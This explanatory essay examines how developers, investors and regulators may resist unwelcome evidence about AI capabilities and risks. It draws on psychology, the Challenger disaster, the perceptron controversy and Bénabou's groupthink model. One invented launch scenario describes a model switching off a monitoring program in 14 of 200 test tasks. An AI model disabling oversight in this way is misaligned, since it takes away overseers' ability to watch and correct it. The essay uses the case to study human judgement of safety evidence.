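# Motivated resistance to evidence about AI capabilities and risks among developers, investors and regulators

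## What motivated resistance to evidence is, and how to tell it from other things

Motivated reasoning occurs when a person's wish to reach a certain conclusion affects how they seek, weigh or remember evidence, usually without their noticing. Psychologists have found it in coffee drinkers, gamblers and political partisans. It may also affect the people who build, fund and regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Their careers, money and policies depend on particular beliefs about what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, and test results, accidents and failed forecasts regularly cast doubt on those beliefs. When they keep those beliefs anyway, critics tend to call it denial. The critics are sometimes right, but a person with good reasons to find the evidence weak can look exactly the same from outside, and so can a person who believes the evidence and is hiding it.

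An interest is what a person or organization stands to gain or lose if others accept a claim, whether money, status, skills or authority. Resistance means giving evidence less weight than equally good evidence pointing the other way. Capability evidence concerns what AI systems can or cannot do, and risk evidence concerns harm they cause or could cause. A person can have an interest in a claim without resisting evidence about it. For example, a surgeon who earns money from an operation may still be right that it works.

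### Kunda's account

The psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of several decades of experiments, is the usual starting point. It distinguishes accuracy goals, where people want the right answer whatever it turns out to be, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. Kunda argued that both work by influencing which memories, beliefs and rules of inference people bring to a problem. People with an accuracy goal pick the methods that seem most appropriate, while those with a directional goal pick the ones most likely to produce the answer they want.

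Wanting to be right can reduce bias. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to have to justify their judgements relied less on ethnic stereotypes when marking essays and gave less weight to first impressions. Telling people they would have to justify their judgements made no difference if they had already seen the information. Extra effort could also make judgements worse. In one experiment, irrelevant details influenced people more when they expected to have to justify their predictions.

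People with a directional goal cannot simply believe what they like, because they feel obliged to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. When they fail, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. But they don't notice that they have searched only part of what they know, or that they would have searched a different part if they had wanted a different conclusion. Kunda borrowed the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this.

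In one of Kunda's own experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine endangered women's health. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the risk as serious. Men showed no such difference, although they had presumably heard the same things about caffeine. The comparison with men matters because critics in the 1970s had argued that existing beliefs could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning. In a later study, readers threatened by a piece of caffeine research rated its methods as less sound than other readers did, but they still recognised which parts of the method were stronger.

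In another experiment in Kunda's review, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one concluding that it deterred crime and one concluding the opposite. Each group complained of small samples and missing controls in the study it disliked. But after reading only one study, and before receiving a list of criticisms, both groups moved towards that study's conclusion. Asking people how they would have judged the same study with the opposite result removed the double standard, but telling them to be objective did not.

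Later research supports this outline but complicates the details. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes the basic effect as robust, but reports only a small tendency to remember welcome facts better than unwelcome ones. Bias is clearest in how people evaluate evidence presented to them, and it seems to be worse when the evidence is ambiguous. AI safety tests often produce ambiguous evidence, because testers must guess whether behaviour in an artificial setting would recur outside it.

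Researchers have not settled whether a financial interest alone is enough to cause bias. Hutmacher and colleagues discuss the view that money and convenience bias people only to the extent that they affect a person's sense of identity. If so, an engineer who takes pride in building safe systems could be harder to convince that a system has a fault than a shareholder with more money at risk.

### What developers, investors and regulators have at stake

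A frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, needs customers and investors to believe that its models are strong and safe enough to use. Its employees' salaries, shares and reputations depend on the same belief. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) found that developers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, were motivated to address risks that threatened the product's success, such as poor performance. They were less motivated when a risk competed with product goals, raised costs or seemed to be someone else's responsibility. This finding about effort doesn't show that the developers resisted evidence, because people can neglect a risk they fully believe in.

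Many investors in late 2026 have money in AI companies and in the chips and data centres that run their models. They can lose it if the models prove weaker or less profitable than promised, or if a serious accident brings lawsuits and restrictions. Investors who stayed out, or bet against AI shares, have the opposite interest. Fund managers also want to protect their reputation for good judgement.

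Regulators, and the politicians above them, have authority, budgets and past decisions to defend. Evidence of serious danger is inconvenient for a government that has promised growth from AI or wants to stay ahead of a rival country. An agency whose job is to control AI has less to gain from evidence that AI is safe. Regulators may also rely on AI companies for technical knowledge. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees through pressure, dependence or shared outlook.

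Motivated resistance can run in any direction. Labs and their backers have reason to resist evidence that AI is weak, or evidence of danger that threatens a product launch. People who have built careers on warning about AI have reason to resist evidence that it is safe, and people whose skills it could replace have reason to resist evidence that it is strong. *Most of my concerns about AI are probably irrelevant* (2026) is by a programmer who likes writing code, doesn't want to manage machines that write it, and admits that motivated reasoning helps in thinking of reasons why programmers might still be paid for work they enjoy. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which people liked the same painting less, and found it less profound, if they thought a machine had made it. Those experiments measure taste more than beliefs about what AI can do, but researchers could also use the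 method, keeping the work the same and changing the label, to study how people judge evidence of capabilities.

Both camps in the argument over AI risk attribute the other's views to psychological motives. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' opinions into chains of reasoning, records six speakers who blamed complacency and denial for delaying AI safety, and one who attributed fear of human extinction to male status anxiety. Since anyone can find a motive for someone else's opinion, a motive shows little about whether that person is resisting evidence until someone checks how they handled the evidence.

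### Five explanations for one launch

In an invented case, a company plans to release a new AI model on a Monday. On the Thursday before, its safety team gives the model 200 simulated office tasks and tells it to leave a monitoring program running. The model switches the program off in 14 of the tasks. Under the company's guidelines, a model fails if it does this in more than five. The launch manager releases the model on Monday anyway, and the chief executive tells customers that it is safe.

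The manager may sincerely think that the test is broken. She decides that the simulated office was unrealistic and that the model probably recognised it as a test. These are respectable objections, as Kunda's account would predict, but she raises them only when the result is unwelcome, which suggests that her belief is biased. If last year's model passed the same test and she put the pass in her launch report without questioning it, her view probably doesn't depend on the quality of the test. If she is sincere, her private messages and personal choices would match what she says in meetings. She might, for example, let the model manage her own email and bank account.

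In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used managers' own home purchases to test whether Wall Street foresaw the American housing crash. They took mid-level managers in mortgage securitisation, the business of bundling home loans into tradable securities, from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and looked up their home purchases in public records. Managers who saw a crash coming should have sold houses, or at least avoided buying more. Instead, the managers in the sample bought second homes and moved into more expensive ones during the boom, and their housing investments did worse than those of lawyers and of stock analysts at similar firms. This counts against the idea that they knew and kept quiet. It is weaker evidence that they were biased because, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, people who assessed the available information rationally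 might also have missed the bubble. The researchers also could not see whether the managers had protected themselves through other investments.

Concealment means knowing that a finding is unwelcome and keeping it from others. The launch manager believes the 14 failures and leaves them out of her report. What she says and does in private would contradict her public position. For example, she might tell a friend that the model is not ready and keep it off her own computer. The mortgage business produced examples of this too. Cheng and colleagues note that lawsuits uncovered emails in which people who helped issue mortgage-based securities called them garbage. The two findings are compatible, since a trader could think a particular security was garbage and still expect house prices in general to hold up.

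The chief executive's assurance might be sales talk, a public statement that the speaker does not believe. The company need not have hidden the test result, and may even have published it in a technical document the same day. The sign of sales talk is a claim that changes with the audience and with the penalty for being wrong, so that customers hear that the model is safe while the board, or a court, hears about the 14 failures. Public statements alone cannot show such a change. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano of the insurer AIG said on an earnings call that it was hard to imagine losing even one dollar on certain mortgage deals. Cheng and colleagues cite the remark as anecdotal evidence of biased belief, but a listener at the time could have taken it for sales talk.

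Or perhaps neither the manager nor the chief executive ever saw the result, because the safety team sent it to a deputy who filed it as a minor issue. In that case, records of who received the finding, in what form, and where it stopped are useful evidence. It also helps to know whether the people in charge change course once they hear about it.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found a failure of this kind behind the loss of the shuttle in January 1986. Engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol worried about how the rubber seals in the booster rockets would perform in the cold, and the company at first advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. The officials who made the final decision did not know about that advice, and the Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched had they known all the facts. Stanley Reinartz,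 a shuttle project manager, confirmed in testimony that he had decided not to take the matter to the next level.

A company can fail like this without its staff wanting it to. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* suggests two mechanisms. One is a collective action problem, in which everyone would prefer more caution but nobody gains by objecting alone. The other is a selection effect, in which the company hires people who already think the risk is small. Its staff then differ from outsiders because of who joined, rather than because working there changed their views.

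The last possibility is that the manager has reasonable doubts about weak evidence. Suppose the test had given false alarms on three earlier models, and the instruction about the monitoring program was badly worded. An honest doubter will usually have pointed out such flaws before seeing the result, and will discount passes as well as failures because of them. She can say what finding would change her mind. She might commission a better test from a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests companies' models, and accept what it finds. Ordering a repeat proves little, because a biased manager would order one too. Repeating the test until the model passes and then stopping suggests bias more strongly.

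### Separating honest doubt from bias

Biased belief and honest doubt are the hardest pair to tell apart, because in both cases the person is sincere in private as well as in public. Even treating good and bad results unequally is not a certain sign of bias, since someone who already has strong grounds for thinking a model safe may reasonably doubt a surprising test before doubting the model. *Reasoning about climate change* makes a similar argument about sources that contradict what a person already knows. *The psychology of experimental psychologists* defends a similar double standard among psychologists, who judged almost identical studies for and against astrology differently, but warns that the habit can be disastrous when people settle on a view too early, from incomplete information.

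*The Fake News Effect* (2020) sets out an experiment that gets round much of this problem. Participants first give their median estimate of some quantity, the value they think the truth is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. They then receive a message that the true answer is greater than their estimate (G) or less than it (L), and they judge how likely the message is to be true. By their own estimate the two messages are equally plausible, so someone without a preference should trust both equally:

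a(G) = a(L)

where a is the person's assessment of the message. If greater is the welcome answer and the person trusts that message more, so that a(G) > a(L), the prior cannot explain the gap. The estimate may itself contain earlier wishful thinking, which the comparison would not catch. A company could borrow the idea by asking managers, before a safety test, how many of the 200 tasks they expect the model to fail, and later comparing how much they trust results above and below that number.

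A simpler safeguard is to have people judge a test before they know its result. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto that measured participants' beliefs and wishes separately and hid a study's results from some of them while they rated its methods. Both beliefs and wishes biased the ratings. Even this design may not fully separate the two, since people may believe something partly because they want it to be true.

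The most direct evidence of motivated resistance is a record of the reasoning itself. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), which studies AI systems that analyse data, holds that showing motive, and not just the influence of a prior, requires step-by-step traces of the analysis. These can show whether the analyst searched harder after an unwelcome result or chose a different method because of it. The same standard suits human analysts. Peter Ditto and David Lopez found such uneven searching in people in 1992. In the account on Decision Science News, participants assessing a student they disliked turned over a few cards of information and stopped, while those who liked the student kept looking for something nice to say.

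Real cases often mix several explanations. The Presidential Commission on the Challenger disaster found that Morton Thiokol had not accepted what early tests implied about the joint's design, and that NASA played the problem down in briefings. When the sociologist Diane Vaughan read the Commission's report, she thought calculating managers had broken the rules. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that she changed her mind when she went through the underlying documents in the National Archives. NASA had followed its own decision process. The shuttle had come back after every repair, so managers came to regard the seal problem as an acceptable risk, and the engineers who warned about the cold did not have enough data to persuade them otherwise.

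## The case that professional interests shape what experts accept

NASA's managers came to accept the faulty seal while following their own agency's rules. Sociologists of science think scientific communities settle on beliefs in a similar way. They argue that even when experts are honest, what they accept depends partly on the evidence and partly on what they trained in, whom they work with and what they would lose by changing their minds.

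In his 1961 paper *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery*, the sociologist Bernard Barber complained that scholars had written a great deal about resistance to science from churches and ideologues but had neglected resistance from scientists themselves. The cultural sources he named were the theories scientists already held, their ideas about proper method, and their religious beliefs. He also named social sources. Scientists discounted discoveries by people of low professional standing and by outsiders to their specialism, they were loyal to learned societies and schools of thought, and older scientists resisted younger ones. In one of Barber's examples, a committee of the British Association rejected a paper by the eminent physicist Lord Rayleigh when his name was missing from it, then found merit in it after learning that he had written it.

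A theory that a scientist already holds, one item on Barber's list, is a prior belief rather than a professional interest, and it may be well founded. Seniority, another item, is closer to an interest, because an older scientist loses standing when a new theory makes old expertise worthless. *Challenging dominant physics paradigms*, a study of dozens of well-qualified physicists who dispute established theories, adds that most scientists have little career incentive to examine unconventional ideas. That is a professional interest, but ignoring such ideas can also be a sensible use of time, since most unconventional ideas in physics are probably wrong.

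### How interests can end a dispute

Barber mostly asked why scientists had resisted discoveries that turned out to be right. From the 1970s, a group at the University of Edinburgh, including Barry Barnes, David Bloor and Donald MacKenzie, thought social causes should explain why scientists accept true claims as well as why they reject them.

Their argument starts from the fact that a determined critic can always raise another objection, such as that the instrument was faulty, the sample odd or the comparison unfair. Harry Collins, a sociologist with similar views, called this "interpretative flexibility". Yet most scientific disputes end, so MacKenzie asked why people found a particular technical argument compelling when they could have kept challenging it.

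Professional interests partly shape what experts accept. A research group that has spent ten years on a technique has students, equipment and a reputation that depend on it. The group will tend to see a failed experiment as a puzzle to solve, while a rival group sees the same failure as a reason to abandon the technique. Both readings may be defensible. The dispute ends when one side can no longer find the money, recruits and allies to keep defending its reading. Textbooks then present the other side's reading as what the evidence showed all along.

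### The perceptron controversy

Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, applied this scheme to a dispute inside AI, using interviews with many of the people involved. The dispute concerned neural networks, which are computing systems made of simple units whose connections change in strength as the system learns from examples. The rival approach, symbolic AI, used programs that manipulated symbols according to rules.

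In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research announced that it was funding the perceptron, a neural network designed by Frank Rosenblatt. In a demonstration, a simulated perceptron correctly identified whether a square was on the left or right of a field in 97 of 100 trials. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected later versions to walk, talk and be conscious. Olazaran points out that the machine classified images by how much they overlapped, so it could not have distinguished a triangle from a square of similar size if both appeared in random positions.

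Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a former schoolmate of Rosenblatt, had worked on neural networks before moving to symbolic AI. In the 1960s he and the mathematician Seymour Papert set out to establish what perceptrons could not do, and they published the results in 1969 as *Perceptrons*. Papert (1988), who did not claim to be neutral, later acknowledged that some hostility lay behind the research, along with a belief that misguided neural network projects were wasting money and effort.

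The simplest example of the limitation is a perceptron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and switches its output on if the total exceeds a threshold θ:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

Suppose the output should be on when exactly one input is on, a function known as exclusive-or. Either input alone must be enough, so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. When both inputs are off, the total is 0 and the output must stay off, so θ cannot be negative. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, so the output also comes on when both inputs are on, and no choice of weights can compute exclusive-or.

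Minsky and Papert proved more general results about perceptrons that take a grid of points as input. In these machines, intermediate units with fixed connections each process a few points, and a single layer of adjustable connections combines their outputs. To tell whether the number of lit points is odd or even, a perceptron needs at least one unit that takes input from the whole grid. To tell whether the lit points form one connected figure, it needs a unit that takes input from more points as the grid grows. Both requirements defeat the purpose of the design, which was to combine many small local observations. An ordinary computer program can do both tasks easily.

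A network with a second layer of adjustable connections can compute exclusive-or. It needs only one extra unit, which comes on only when both inputs are on and then subtracts enough from the total to keep the output off. Researchers knew this well before 1969. J. K. Hawkins explained it in a 1961 review and added that nobody had a general method for training the middle units. Minsky and Papert had no comparable proof about multilayer networks. They offered an "intuitive judgement" that the extension would be sterile, and called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem.

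Many readers nevertheless took Minsky and Papert's book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, cited the lack of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their own approach. Olazaran attributes that lack to how the perceptron dispute ended. According to a 1988 study for the Pentagon's research agency (ARPA in the 1960s, later DARPA), Minsky and Papert had shown that the perceptron could not handle exclusive-or, and the agency had then largely abandoned neural networks.

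ARPA's choice of symbolic AI mattered because the agency supplied about 75% of American AI funding between 1964 and 1974, by one estimate that Olazaran cites. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at ONR, recalled that his office could offer a project $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. Rosenblatt depended on ONR and never got the sums he wanted for larger machines. Rivals' opinions may have been one reason, but he also had no security clearance because of his links to the peace movement, and Denicoff thought he promised too little practical benefit. Opinions did affect a neural network group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) that switched to robotics. Its leader, Charles Rosen, needed at least a year and a half to sell the new project to ARPA, partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons.

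In the mid-1980s researchers developed back-propagation, a method for training the middle layers of a neural network by passing errors backwards through it. The field grew from about 200 researchers to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988, and the accepted history changed as well. In 1981 Minsky had told an interviewer that *Perceptrons*, his 1969 book with Papert, had put a stop to papers on perceptrons. By 1988 Papert was complaining that the AI field had appropriated the book as proof that neural networks were universally bad, when more than half of it reported findings in their favour. The theorems had not changed since 1969, and Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, treats the revised history as further evidence that the mathematics had never settled the dispute.

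### Perhaps the networks did not work

A simpler explanation for the decline, which Olazaran's own interviews support, is that researchers could not find a way to train multilayer networks. Bernard Widrow said that his group at Stanford "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". By the mid-1960s the group had moved on to adaptive filters, which use the same learning rule and which engineers later put into modems and telephone echo cancellers. Rosen said that his SRI group never solved the training problem either, and that everybody was aware of it. Both groups had left the field before *Perceptrons* came out. Rosenblatt had listed fifteen unsolved problems in 1962.

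These researchers had built careers on neural networks and would have gained more than anyone if the networks had worked, yet they accepted that the networks had not. If professional interests decided what experts believe, Widrow should have taken much longer to accept this.

Hardware also limited neural networks. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at ONR, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an online essay about the episode, argues that the networks' many parallel connections would have needed unaffordable amounts of silicon.

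But technical failure explains only why people left, not why a theorem about one layer was taken to discredit every kind of neural network. In a 1970 review, Rosenblatt's colleague David Block wrote that people who worked on perceptrons had never regarded the single-layer machine as the finished design. He added that human beings cannot tell whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, so failing at that task hardly disqualifies a model of perception. By then few people were left in the field to argue this, and those in symbolic AI had no reason to.

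Professional interests probably influenced how widely people applied the verdict and how long it lasted more than they influenced the original loss of confidence. Nobody can say how much sooner back-propagation would have arrived with more money. Denicoff thought it too easy to assume that funding would have made the difference.

### Finding an interest for every belief

The obvious objection is that a historian can find an interest behind any belief. Minsky had given up on neural networks, which gave him a reason to want them to fail. But if he had joined Rosenblatt instead, a historian could have explained that just as easily by pointing to his own early work on them, which gave him a reason to want them to succeed.

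Olazaran's version is especially open to this objection. He holds that one side's technical superiority results from a dispute ending, so it cannot be why the dispute ended. This is a useful working rule because it stops historians from assuming that the winners were bound to win, but it goes too far as a general claim. It rules out from the start the possibility that symbolic AI won for a while because its programs worked better.

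Explaining a belief by someone's interests is more convincing when the interest is named in advance and used to predict who will believe what. It is also more convincing when people with different interests judge the same evidence, as the men and women did in Kunda's caffeine experiment. The strongest test would be a case in which the interest suddenly disappears while the evidence stays the same.

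### The certainty trough

MacKenzie's best-known idea, the certainty trough, predicts that the people with the fewest doubts about a technology are neither the closest to the work nor the furthest from it. The idea came out of his research on the accuracy of nuclear missiles, and MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, used it to correct the assumption that people trust a technology more the closer they are to it. The people who produce the knowledge, such as engineers who test guidance systems, have some doubts because they know where the tests are weak. People who rely on the technology and are committed to it, but did not produce the evidence, have the fewest. People who are alienated from it, or committed to a rival, have the most. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the work therefore has a trough in the middle. In the missile case, the strongest doubters included supporters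 of bomber aircraft such as Barry Goldwater, who made the missiles' supposed accuracy an issue in the 1964 presidential campaign.

Applying MacKenzie's trough to today's AI companies is conjecture, since he was not writing about them. The trough would predict that the researchers who built a new model's safety tests have some doubt that it is safe to release. Executives and investors, who see a summary of the results, would be the most confident, and outside critics who distrust the company would be the least confident. On the claim that AI will soon do most office work, critics who think AI is mostly hype would be doubtful, but those who fear AI might believe it as firmly as any investor does. The prediction therefore only makes sense for one claim at a time. A survey could test it by asking all of these groups about the same claims.

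*Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a post from a university reading group, objects that the graph combines two things on one axis, how familiar people are with the work and whose side they are on. The earlier objection then applies again, because a researcher could protect the theory from every counterexample by labelling anyone who expresses strong doubts as alienated.

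The dip might also come from missing information rather than motives. An executive could be overconfident because the warnings never reached her, as with the officials who launched Challenger. If so, reading the full test report should lower her confidence to about the researchers' level.

### What happens when a star scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a generation grows up that is used to it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this claim in American biomedical research in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* A leading scientist's death is close to an ideal test because it removes that person's influence from a field without changing the existing evidence.

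From a list of 12,935 elite life scientists, the researchers identified the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. They then used an algorithm that groups articles by content, without using citation or collaboration links, to find the 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had recently worked. They compared these with 31,142 subfields whose elite scientists had lived, matched by the journal and year of a key article, its number of authors and citations, and the scientist's age.

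In simplified form, they estimated

log(expected articles per year) = β₁ × after + β₂ × after × lost + controls

where "after" is 1 in the years following the death and "lost" is 1 for subfields that lost a star. Comparison subfields take the date of death from the subfield they are matched with. β₁ captures the change that would have happened anyway, and β₂ captures the effect of losing the star. The controls allow for the subfield's age, the calendar year and lasting differences between subfields.

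After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published less in the subfield. Everyone else published more, by 8.6% on average according to the working-paper version of the study by Azoulay and colleagues. The increase came mainly from researchers from other fields. These newcomers were doing more than replacing the star's lost output, since they drew on different earlier research and their articles were unusually likely to become highly cited.

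Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. Fewer than 1% of the stars sat on the panels that review applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of the field. The prospect of challenging a famous scientist seems to have been enough to deter outsiders. But fewer of them arrived where the stars' surviving collaborators formed a tight group or held positions that let them limit access to funding and publication.

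The study by Azoulay and colleagues is much stronger evidence than a single historical case, but it measures what scientists published rather than what they believed. The outsiders may have thought for years that the star was wrong and decided that a public fight wasn't worth it. The result therefore shows that eminent scientists affect which ideas others pursue, but not that they themselves gave unwelcome evidence too little weight. Earlier studies that looked more directly at who accepts revolutionary ideas found little support for the claim that established scientists are slower to do so than novices. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their findings to fields organised differently from the life sciences, such as particle physics, with its huge teams and expensive equipment. In this respect, a frontier AI lab is more like particle physics than a typical biology laboratory.

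### Two accounts from inside the field

Before AI had become a profession, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, suspected that people's interests influenced their views on whether machines could think. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) describes a "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they are impossible. Turing didn't bother to refute it and suggested that consolation would be more appropriate. He thought that people rarely put the objection so openly but that it affected most of those who considered the question. He expected it to be strongest among intellectuals, because they value the power of thinking highly and tend to base their belief in human superiority on it. He offered this as an observation, without supporting evidence.

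Yoshua Bengio helped develop the multilayer networks behind modern AI. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the danger of losing control of very capable AI. He understood the argument intellectually but went on feeling good about his own work, "somehow looking the other way". He told himself that human-level AI was decades or centuries off, that AI would bring great benefits long before then, and that nobody could design safety measures for systems that did not yet exist.

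When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two its performance had impressed him, and during 2023 he cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He says he didn't accept this sooner because it meant questioning the value of his life's work and facing the possibility that he had contributed to something very destructive.

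Bengio's account fits Kunda's theory closely, but it may not be accurate. The people in Kunda's experiments didn't notice their own biases, so Bengio may not be able to identify his by looking back. His reasons for not worrying were also reasonable in 2019, when AI systems were far weaker, and he changed his mind within months of seeing a much stronger one. An unbiased researcher might have done the same. He also still has interests after changing his mind in 2023, because he now has a public reputation for warning about AI, and he says that cognitive biases most likely still affect his thinking.

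By his own account, he also neglected Russell's argument before 2022 more than he disbelieved it, accepting that it deserved attention but giving it very little. The search for ChatGPT's failures is better evidence of resistance to an unwelcome result, although a researcher who had hoped ChatGPT would succeed would have had good reason to run the same tests.

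## The case that organisations and markets deny bad news together

Bengio's account concerns one person looking away from an argument. In a company or a market, whether one person looks away may depend on whether everyone else does. The economist Roland Bénabou (2013) modelled this mathematically in *Groupthink*. In his model, a group can deny bad news that each member would have faced alone, even though nobody pressures anyone and everyone has the same information.

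### Bénabou's model

The model has three dates. First, everyone in a group hears the same news about a joint project, which is good with probability q and bad otherwise. Anyone who hears bad news either accepts it or denies it, for instance by explaining it away or not thinking about it. Next, each person decides whether to work on the project, and spends some time looking forward to the outcome or dreading it. Finally the outcome arrives, and each person receives

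U₂ = θ[αe + (1 − α)ē]

Here e is 1 if the person works on the project and 0 if not, ē is the average of e for everyone else, and α is the weight of the person's own choice. The project is worth θ if everybody works on it. θ equals θH after good news and a lower value, θL, after bad news. If θL is negative, the work does harm.

Seen from the first date, a person's total payoff is

U₀ = −M + δE₀[−ce + sE₁(U₂)] + δ²E₀(U₂)

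M is the cost of denying the news (zero for someone who accepts it), c is the cost of working, and δ gives later payoffs less weight. E₀ and E₁ are the person's expectations at the first and second dates. The unusual term is s, which measures how strongly people's prospects affect their feelings in advance. If s is zero, denial brings no comfort and only leads to bad decisions.

Bénabou assumes that someone who knows the news is bad will stop working, and that someone who has denied it will carry on. To see who denies it, set δ to 1 and M to 0, and suppose that a fraction λ of the other people accept the bad news. Someone who accepts it stops, but still receives (1 − α)(1 − λ)θL because of the people who carry on, and feels this in advance with strength s. Someone who denies it pays c, adds αθL to the outcome, and meanwhile believes with probability r that the news was good. Subtracting one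 payoff from the other gives

gain from denial = sr[θH − θL + (1 − α)λθL] − [c − (1 + s)αθL]

The last bracket is the loss from carrying on by mistake, which doesn't depend on other people. Other people matter only through the term (1 − α)λθL, which shrinks towards zero as fewer of them accept the news. When θL is negative, the term counts against denial, so denial by others makes denial more attractive. When θL is positive, the term counts in favour of it, so denial by others makes denial less attractive.

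If my colleagues' refusal to accept bad news will hurt me, accepting it myself means accepting that harm too. If their enthusiasm helps me, as when teammates keep trying hard in a match they will probably lose, the news is less bad and easier to face. Bénabou calls this rule "Mutually Assured Delusion".

### Five labs in a race

Suppose five labs are racing to build a more powerful model, and the heads of all five see a test showing that their shared training method is unsafe. Before the test, each head thought the method was 80% likely to be safe (q = 0.8). If all five race, the result is worth 10 to each head if the method is safe and −10 if it is not. Each lab contributes a fifth of the result (α = 0.2), the effort of racing lowers a head's payoff by 1, and s is 0.25. These numbers are invented, but they meet Bénabou's conditions. The table gives one head's total payoff after the bad test.

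| | The other four stop | The other four keep racing |
|---|---|---|
| She faces the result | 0 | −10 |
| She denies it | −0.5 | −9.5 |

Denial always lowers her payoff by 3, because she races when she should have stopped, which takes 1 in effort and adds 2 to the damage. But she also feels a quarter of her expected payoff now. If the others stop, denial lets her expect 10 instead of 0, which lifts her mood by 2.5, less than the 3 she loses. If the others race, denial lets her expect a payoff of 6 instead of a loss of 8, which lifts her mood from −2 to 1.5. That gain of 3.5 is more than the 3 she loses, so she is better off denying the result.

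In that case she expects 6 rather than 10 because she knows her own habits. Someone who always denies bad news would remember a good test result even if the real one was bad, so she learns nothing from the memory and falls back on her original 80%.

Whether all five heads face the result or all five deny it, none of them has a reason to change. Yet each ends up with 0 if they all face it and −9.5 if they all deny it. With the other numbers unchanged, the head of a single lab that bore the whole outcome itself (α = 1) would deny the result only if s were above 1.1.

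### What the result depends on

Collective denial and collective realism are both possible in Bénabou's model when

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

and s lies in a middle range. The right-hand side is the harm that other people's denial does to each person, 8 in the example, and the left-hand side is 4. The middle range for s runs only from about 0.21 to 0.30. Below it, all five heads face the result, and above it they all deny it. Small changes in temperament can therefore tip the whole group, but nobody has measured s for the head of an AI lab.

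For people to deny bad news together, they must also be unable to escape the consequences of each other's mistakes. A lab head who stops her own work could still be harmed by an accident at a rival lab. An employee who can sell her shares and move to another industry has less reason to deny bad news.

The model's result depends less on anticipatory feelings than it seems to. In another version, people have accurate memories and no such feelings, but they prefer to find out later rather than sooner. Refusing to look at information still spreads through the group when other people's ignorance adds to the risk each person bears.

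Two of the model's assumptions fit AI poorly. In the model, everyone receives the same clear signal, but two lab heads could honestly disagree about what a safety test means. Nobody in the model gains by finishing first either, whereas a lab head might fully believe a bad test result and keep racing because the prize for winning is large, or because she thinks a rival would be more careless. So if five labs carried on after a bad result, that wouldn't show that any of them was in denial.

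### Managers, investors and regulators

Denial spreads down a hierarchy because managers can hurt workers much more than workers can hurt managers. If a manager continues with a doomed project, her staff may lose their jobs whatever they believe, so facing the facts brings them only dread. If she responds sensibly to the warning, the news is less frightening and easier to accept. Bénabou proves that when this imbalance is large enough, and for some range of temperaments, workers will deny bad news if their manager always does, and accept it if she is a realist. They do this without being ordered to, and they sincerely share her view rather than pretending to agree for fear of losing a promotion.

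In the market version, investors already hold assets that they cannot easily sell when bad news arrives. If other investors keep expanding, the eventual price falls further. The lower price makes new investment less worthwhile, which discourages denial, but it also increases the loss each investor would have to admit on existing holdings. Denial spreads if those holdings are large compared with the new investment. It also requires a plausible story about why prices should rise, and new technologies usually provide one. Bénabou adds, without modelling it formally, that regulators may start to believe in a soft landing once a crash would ruin their own reputations.

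In the model, denial that harms others lowers everyone's average payoff. Denial gives people comfort after bad news, but this is cancelled out because people who habitually deny bad news can't fully enjoy good news. A group would therefore benefit from protecting dissenters in advance, although its members may all prefer not to listen once the bad news arrives.

Experiments support the model's account of individuals. Bénabou cites two in which people received objective information about their IQ rank and reacted less to bad news than to good. Some paid to avoid learning their exact score. The bias disappeared when the experimenters assigned ranks at random, so that a low rank did not reflect on the person. But in 2013 he acknowledged that there was still no formal study of motivated thinking across a whole firm or market.

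### What Wall Street managers did with their own money

If employees are only pretending to agree with their bosses, their private choices should reveal their doubts. Bénabou notes that Enron's employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in the company's shares, and that most never moved the money, though they could have at almost any time. Cheng and colleagues tested private choices more systematically by comparing those of mortgage securitisation managers with those of people who had no special knowledge of housing.

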